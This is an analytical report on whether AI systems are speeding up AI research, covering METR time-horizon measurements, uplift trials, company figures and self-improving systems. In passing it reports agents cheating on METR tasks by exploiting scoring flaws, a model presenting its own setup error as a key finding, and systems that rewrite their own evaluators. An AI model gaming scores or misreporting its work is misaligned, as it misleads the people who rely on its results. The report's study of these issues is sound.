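Money and office politics could also slow self-improvement. However good the agents become, senior staff will still decide which projects get chips worth billions of dollars. Lambert doesn't think this slows research much, but he expects it never to go away. When he was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, people were excited about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of neural networks, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to achieve more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace the best researchers soon.

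AutoML is a weak precedent because it searched through options that people had laid out in advance, whereas today's agents write code, run experiments and propose their own changes. Lambert supports his other points mostly with his experience of training models, which is valuable but cannot show how large the losses will be when AI is much better at managing AI. His view also allows for dramatic change. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without producing models of a very different nature. He sees self-improvement mainly as a way to sustain progress while its costs rise exponentially, but says that breakthroughs requiring real imagination would change his mind.

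### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues for the loop's strength. He argues that AI's impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Companies may therefore need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

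On that model's scale, where the threshold is 1, a loop five to ten times too weak has a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. The economists' own figure is about 0.6, which is much closer to the threshold. That figure relies on the fourfold gain from using AI that Anthropic's engineers reported. Technical workers in a METR survey that the economists also cite reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Substituting those gains, with no other change, makes the loop about three and a half to seven times too weak, which accounts for most of Naam's range. At the other extreme, using the highest published estimate of how fast algorithms are improving removes the gap.

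Naam measures the self-improvement loop at its current strength, but the loop is changing. If it starts five to ten times too weak, it needs two to three and a half doublings in strength to reach the threshold, and nobody knows how long each would take. Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the loop is getting stronger. After Naam wrote, METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. His argument that there was no sign of runaway acceleration therefore needs updating, although a doubling in pace is not yet runaway acceleration.

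In their note for METR (2026), two of the economists behind the model also considered possible bottlenecks, including data, chips for training and experiments, and abilities too specialised to help with all of AI research. They did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic. He considers the case well argued but notes that it depends on many assumptions.

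Naam admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also expects AI to progress far faster than almost any other technology. His estimate is a fair reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but it does not show how many years remain before one could begin.

### Ten times faster without an explosion

The factors that slow self-improvement have to be very strong to make progress safe. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times as fast and then gives no further boost. Progress would follow the same curve as before, without self-sustaining feedback or an asymptote, but the world would get a decade of AI progress every year. This could happen while people still did a tenth of the work, if AI did the rest in almost no time.

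The danger comes from everything that does not speed up by the same amount. Ord lists AI safety research, careful discussion inside the companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. If a safety team needed six months to design and check a new test, the models would meanwhile advance by as much as they once did in five years. A company three months behind the leader would be behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress, which makes it more likely that one company takes everything.

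## Tests of how well AI systems do AI research

How much bottlenecks slow self-improvement depends on how much of a researcher's job AI can already do. Researchers can measure this directly by giving AI systems research tasks and comparing their results with people's. AI now beats skilled people at some of these tasks, mainly those where a program can check the answer. It is weaker at deciding what is worth doing, which is also the hardest ability to test.

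### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *time horizon* measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

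A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The people timed are professionals who are as unfamiliar with the project as a new hire would be. Someone who knew the project would be quicker, so the horizon doesn't mean that AI can do whatever an employee does in two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

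In 2019, GPT-2 had a horizon of a few seconds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table shows later estimates. Those up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The next comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a METR report of May 2026. The last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information's coverage of METR's November update.

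| Model | 50% time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Best public model, early 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–61 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about a working week | – |

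METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days among models released since 2023, with an error range of 107 to 161. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November update. The choice of tasks accounts for some of the acceleration since 2023. With METR's older set, the doubling time for that period was 165 days. The new set cut the horizons of two early GPT-4 models by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent.

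ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. None of the variations changed the doubling time by 10 per cent or more, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

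Horizons are much shorter when the work has to be reliable. For the best public models of early 2026, Metavert gives 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate but only about an hour and a half at 80 per cent. If a research project had three 12-hour steps, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success, all three would succeed only one time in eight unless somebody caught and repaired the failures.

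### Why the measurements are getting harder

METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. *Time Horizon 1.1* has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. METR warns that any time horizon above 16 hours measured with these tasks is unreliable. Agents also cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

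METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. But METR also relied on background information and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. If outside testers need the developer's help to learn how capable a model is, their tests are a weaker independent check just when ability is rising fastest.

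METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in it that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, and the open-ended tasks show part of the difficulty. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI in one task, and METR's researchers found none of the results clearly useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can check whether code runs, but experts have to judge whether a new test is any good. Experts are slow and expensive, and they may disagree.

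### How a metric can turn steady progress into a jump

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling.

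As a simplified example, suppose that each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except that the four doublings from 2 to 32 minutes together add only one unit. Suppose also that an AI's ability rises by one unit every six months.

| Month | Ability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute |
| 6 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 12 | 2 | 32 minutes |
| 18 | 3 | 64 minutes |
| 24 | 4 | 128 minutes |

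Ability improved at the same rate throughout, but the horizon doubles, grows 16-fold and then goes back to doubling. Anyone looking only at the last column would think there had been a breakthrough between months 6 and 12.

Some of the acceleration in 2024 was probably an artefact of this kind. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 3's horizon at about four minutes in March 2024. Eleven months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour, and most of the doublings in between fell in the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

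Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of 12 hours about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the horizon doubled every three to four months. The artefact cannot explain this growth, because the horizon was already well above 30 minutes. The error range for early 2026 makes the rate uncertain. A horizon of 5 hours would imply a doubling time of about five months, and one of 61 hours would imply two months.

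### Whether AI makes researchers faster

Time horizons measure AI working alone, but most research still combines AI with people. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer with it, but afterwards still believed that it had saved them about 20 per cent. People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, so staff surveys of AI's effect on productivity may be unreliable.

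The slowdown result is out of date. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a follow-up study suggested that newer models do make developers materially faster, but the method no longer worked well. Some developers refused to take part, or held back particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. The study therefore lost many of the cases in which AI would have helped most, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one. Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time from the start to the end of a task no longer measured how much of their own time they spent on it.

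METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids both problems. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

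The pilot comes close to measuring how much research effort rises when AI gets better, which Cunningham and colleagues had to infer for their growth model. A series of such trials, each comparing one model with its successor, could show whether the feedback is getting stronger. But the pilot covers only one task, with a result that can be measured by time. An equal gain in choosing research questions would be much harder to detect.

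### Three tests at Anthropic

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times faster.

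Progress on this task is striking, but a 52-fold speedup here does not mean Claude could make a company's main training run 52 times faster. The starting code clearly had a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already spent years tuning the code for their largest models. The human figure also covers at most one working day, so it does not show how far a person could get in a month.

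A second test gave Claude agents more freedom. They worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent.

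The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. They worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people working ordinary hours would do in a week. The computing power cost about $18,000, or a little over $22 an hour. At that price, a company may not mind that the agents are less efficient.

People had still chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. Agents that try many ideas against a single score may settle on methods that happen to suit one small experiment, and a method must work at full scale to help build a better successor. The test is therefore good evidence that agents can run a research project once somebody has defined success, but weaker evidence that their discoveries will help build the next generation of models.

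In a third test, Anthropic tried to measure judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions, each just before a researcher went in an unhelpful direction, and asked different models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. The improvement between models is informative, but the 64 per cent does not mean that Claude chooses better than researchers in general, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

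### Epoch AI grades models on its own work

Epoch AI gives models the work its staff do, such as planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met those standards, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI). Leading on benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model meets a research organisation's standards for its staff.

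*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the previous round, in October, in more detail. The best models then were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 65 per cent. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

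Hong and colleagues explain that a score of 65 per cent means the output met 65 per cent of the criteria, and that Epoch would reject or revise such work from an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automated laboratory that made this mistake could use its next round of experiments to investigate a problem that did not exist.

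However, Epoch removes tasks from the test once AI can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and its staff now use AI for part of that job. The finding that no model met the standard therefore partly reflects which tasks remain. A smooth rise in scores can also hide an abrupt change in how people use AI. If a model goes from 65 to 95 per cent, a person may still have to check everything, but the last five points could let Epoch hand over the whole task.

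### Systems that improve parts of themselves

Some AI systems already run a small loop of self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes two kinds of loop. *Bounded self-refinement* improves a system against a standard the system cannot change, such as a set of software tests. *Open-ended* self-improvement also changes the standard or the method of improvement. Nearly all the papers concern the bounded kind.

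In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, a fixed evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one of the computations used in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. That computation took up roughly a twentieth of Gemini's total training time, so the total fell by only about 1 per cent. The improvement did feed back into AI development, but halving the training time would take about 70 separate savings of that size.

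The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, edits the code of an AI agent, including the agent's tools and way of working, and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. Over the 80 rounds of the published run, it raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 20 to 50 per cent. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the system could only find better ways to use the model's existing abilities. Newer models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench, according to Anthropic, which suggests that the slower process of training better models had more room to raise scores.

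In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch loop, released in 2026, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. In one run of about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes and kept the 20 or so that lowered the model's prediction errors. Together, these changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. At the long-run rate of progress, a factor of two and a half a year, researchers would take about six or seven weeks to achieve the same gain. But this was a single run on one small model, and another run might not yield as much.

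All three loops depend on a score that is easy to obtain and trustworthy. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 69 per cent of 45 self-improving systems check their progress against a target that a machine can verify. Nearly all of them improve without changing the procedure they use to find improvements. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement has been strongest where the checks are strongest, as with formal proofs, and weakest where a model has to assess itself.

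Even reliable tests do not guarantee lasting gains. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which a model trained on sound coding tests improved at first, but then its success rate collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. In other work, the best of 34 ways to spend more computing power on a model's answers added about 7 percentage points, at roughly 20 times the cost. On a benchmark of reusable instructions for agents, human-written instructions raised success rates by 16 points, while AI-written ones made no measurable difference.

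A few systems have begun to revise the standards they are judged by. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators along with its agents, on the grounds that a fixed test stops being useful as the agents improve. This removes that limit, but a rising score might then mean only that the test has become easier. Chen and colleagues add that even a better evaluator does not settle which problems deserve attention. They also warn that companies publish only part of their work, so the survey may be missing the most advanced loops.

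## Evidence from inside AI companies

Tests of individual research tasks cannot show whether a company's researchers, chips and AI agents together are producing better models faster than before. Only the companies have the records needed to tell, such as the scores of unreleased models and the computing power used in each training run. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published some figures of this kind, but their accounts conflict. Anthropic also let outsiders examine its records.

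### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

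Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, those that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have accelerated in the same way.

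The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Because the index puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, it also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed. Under other assumptions the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration, so the index alone doesn't establish a doubling.

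A single leap could also look like a faster pace. If Anthropic had gained a year's worth of progress overnight and then returned to its old speed, it would still have made two years' progress in twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could fit this explanation, with Claude Mythos as the leap. The unreleased models make it much less plausible, because they continue along the steeper line. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, because this can be long before the public release and some models have no public release date.

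When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have understated how good its earlier models were, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the comparison with rivals misleading. The evidence METR was able to publish does not show which explanation is right.

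### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, with one saying hiring was probably the biggest cause.

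According to Brinsa, a researcher told METR in an interview that programming a new idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, but that they now try far more ideas. In this example, AI removes the programming delay, but a person still comes up with the idea and interprets the result. METR reports that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

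METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives this as one reason the report matters despite its limits. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several bottlenecks, so other researchers cannot compare it with the arguments about experiments and chips that lead some of them to expect a slowdown.

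### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the labour uplift at about ten, meaning that without AI the researchers would have to work ten times as fast to match their present output. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps.

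Cotra begins with "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, because a model's ability depends on it. If computing power and algorithms had each been responsible for half of the progress, computing power would still supply half a unit of progress a year, since it is growing at its old rate. Algorithms would then have to supply one and a half units for the total to reach two, so they would have to improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms had been responsible for two thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

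Researchers need both chips for experiments and their own time to find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, using a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas. If the supply of chips stays fixed, the pace of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. To estimate the size of this effect with the standard growth equation, suppose that algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year and that β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.4. After six months at double the old pace, efficiency is 1.7 times as high as it would otherwise have been, and labour has to be about one and a half times as large to make up for the harder ideas. The required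 uplift therefore rises from 4 to about 6. After six months at triple the old pace, it rises from 9 to about 22. Cotra's round figure of ten lies between 6 and 22.

A tenfold uplift is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in one another's way. Cotra imagines each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

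Much of the result depends on the assumption that labour and chips matter equally. The next table shows the uplift under other weights, before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Weight of labour in research | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

A modest uplift is enough to explain METR's finding if labour counts for more than chips, but the uplift has to be enormous if labour counts for less. If labour and chips are strong complements, even an unlimited uplift might not be enough. In the earlier illustration with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort, so AI labour alone could not have made algorithms improve three times as fast.

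The uplift estimate depends just as much on the size of the acceleration. Suppose again that algorithms had supplied half of all progress and that labour has a weight of one half. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is 1.4, the figure for all developers, the uplift would be about 3.2. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or of 3, which would imply an uplift of about 2.6 or 25 respectively. Cotra herself says that a figure well above or below ten is plausible.

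She finds some support in informal polls from October, in which Anthropic employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. The employees voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The close match with her calculation also adds little, because her range runs from 3 to 25 and a poll result of 5 or 20 would have fit it too.

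### Whether the loop is getting stronger

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will take over all of AI research sooner than expected, and moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that. He separates the two conclusions because a large uplift could be a one-off benefit, like a tool that saves every researcher a day a week.

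For the second conclusion, he divides the feedback loop into three links and asks what METR's findings reveal about each.

Davidson now thinks that improvements in AI models add much more research labour than he previously believed. If METR is right, AI has added a great deal of labour at Anthropic, while the models have gained only about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. He would have expected that much extra labour to require much better models.

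The extra labour then has to produce more research. The doubling counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, on which extra labour hardly helps unless the supply of chips also grows faster. But Davidson finds a milder view more plausible, in which chips limit progress to several times today's pace. A doubling does not test that view, because progress has not yet come near the supposed limit. Some algorithmic improvements may also work only in very large training runs. If researchers need ever larger runs to find the next improvement, progress could slow sharply once the runs stop growing.

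The last link is between research and better models. If AI did not cause all of the acceleration in late 2025, this link may be stronger than researchers thought. Davidson points out that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to believe instead that research improves models more than expected, unless hiring or the supply of chips for experiments also sped up. A self-sustaining loop is more likely if either AI caused the acceleration or research is more productive than expected, but he still thinks it "could go either way".

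In the calibrated model by Cunningham and colleagues, research becomes self-sustaining if each point on the capabilities index raises research effort by about 15 per cent. Whether AI has reached that threshold depends heavily on how much research needs chips as well as labour. Suppose AI had increased research labour tenfold over 16 points, the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Each point would then have added about 15 per cent to research labour, which would meet the threshold if research needed only labour. But if chips count for half, as Cotra assumes, ten times the labour produces only about 3.2 times the research effort, or 7.5 per cent per point, half of what is required. The models that Anthropic was using internally in October were probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower both per-point figures, although the latest points may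 have contributed more than the average.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's data show that the amount of code each engineer added to the company's codebase per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Over the same period, Claude's share of the code rose from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

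In a note for METR, the researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how much an eightfold increase in code would raise total research output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If code and other work are equally important and can partly replace each other, total output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the output.

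In Kwa's figures, the answer hardly changes even if more code is a poor replacement for thinking, reading and discussion.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift for the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In the first row, extra code has little value by itself, so researchers spend the time they save on other work. They still produce eight times as much code, so AI must have made each hour of coding 23 times as productive. In the last row, code can replace most other work, so researchers spend nearly all day producing it, and coding only needs to be about four times as fast. The two effects nearly cancel. Kwa notes that this is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when code output increases about 7.4 times, which is close to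 eight.

The weak point is the count of lines of code. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code for the same kind of task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become wordier to the same extent, the true increase is 4.4-fold, and the uplift is only about 2 in the version of Kwa's model where AI helps less with important code than with trivial code. People also use AI to write programs that they would never have bothered with before. Anthropic reports that Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that would have taken a person about four years. The fixes made one kind of error a thousand times rarer, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they did not save the company four years of planned work.

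Wordier AI code probably does not explain most of the recent growth in code per person. Kwa reports that code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and newer models do not seem to write much wordier code. His central estimate for the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

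Kwa's figure is far below Cotra's ten. Cotra's may be too high, but Kwa's also describes the spring and counts only the help with code. If code per person kept growing as it did in the first half of 2026, it would reach 15 to 26 times the old level by the last quarter, which by the square-root rule means an uplift of about four to five. To reach ten, AI would also have to make the rest of a researcher's work roughly four to seven times as productive. The test in which Claude increasingly improved on researchers' unhelpful next steps suggests that AI helps with judgement, but it didn't measure how much time this saves.

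Kwa's analysis shows why a company's researchers can work much faster while its overall progress speeds up only moderately. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speedup is the labour uplift raised to the power 0.55, with computing power held constant. An uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed requires an uplift of about 3.5. In April, Anthropic had said its acceleration was well short of a doubling, and most of Kwa's estimates are consistent with that.

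### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives figures on the tasks that the company's researchers assign to AI agents. In October 2026, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate varied greatly by type of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models.

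A rise in an agent's success rate from 23 to 46 per cent can more than double the time it saves. Suppose that a task takes a researcher three hours, that explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and that the researcher has to redo every failure from scratch. Delegating then saves an average of about 11 minutes per task at 23 per cent and about 53 minutes at 46 per cent, nearly five times as much. On the same assumptions, the saving for monitoring training runs would be almost two hours.

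Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so these success rates don't come from a fixed test. As agents improve, researchers will probably give them harder tasks, and the rise in success rates would then understate the improvement. A large increase in the number of easy requests would make the rise overstate it.

Earlier, in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) said that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the figures above, because a system can do some tasks of that length and still fail more than half of much shorter ones. OpenAI said that its people still set priorities and judge results, and it expected the overall pace of progress to rise less than the measures of daily activity.

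Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. That figure does not measure how much time AI saved, because a change that once took a day might now need only ten minutes of a person's attention and still count towards the 88 per cent.

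Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, described the situation differently in an interview published in late November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The accounts may differ because the pace changed in the meantime, or because AI helped with many things without changing the index's trend. People also tend to be less exact in interviews than in technical reports.

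### Why the companies' accounts differ

Part of the disagreement may arise because the change is small and the measurements are imprecise. If AI doubles the labour uplift at a company where algorithms supply half of all progress, and labour and chips contribute equally to improving those algorithms, then algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast. Given how widely METR's estimates for Anthropic vary, few indices would reliably show a change of that size. Google DeepMind could therefore truthfully report no significant speedup even if its researchers were getting twice as much done.

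By the same calculation, a moderate difference between companies in their use of AI might look large. An uplift of two is hard to see in the index, while an uplift of nine doubles the slope. Anthropic may have had better internal models in 2026, or its staff may have reorganised their work around them sooner. Companies can also differ in how much of their progress comes from chips. If a company adds chips faster than before, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 4 Argon, the contribution of AI labour is harder to isolate.

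The comparison also depends on the starting point. If Anthropic progressed slowly before late 2025, its later progress would look faster even if it were now moving at the same speed as everyone else. Google DeepMind's steady line could then mean that it had been progressing quickly all along. Checking this would require measuring all three companies with the same index over the same period, including their unreleased models, which no outsider has been able to do.

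Commercial interests probably influence the accounts too, but not always in the same direction. Anthropic's coming share sale gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. It also had reasons to make its progress look slow, because rapid self-improvement alarms regulators and its own safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. Readers can't tell from a company's interest alone whether its account overstates or understates the pace.

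### What staff believe and what companies release

Many of these figures depend on employees' impressions. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question was better than most because it asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which excludes programs they write only because AI makes them easy to write. Anthropic still expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

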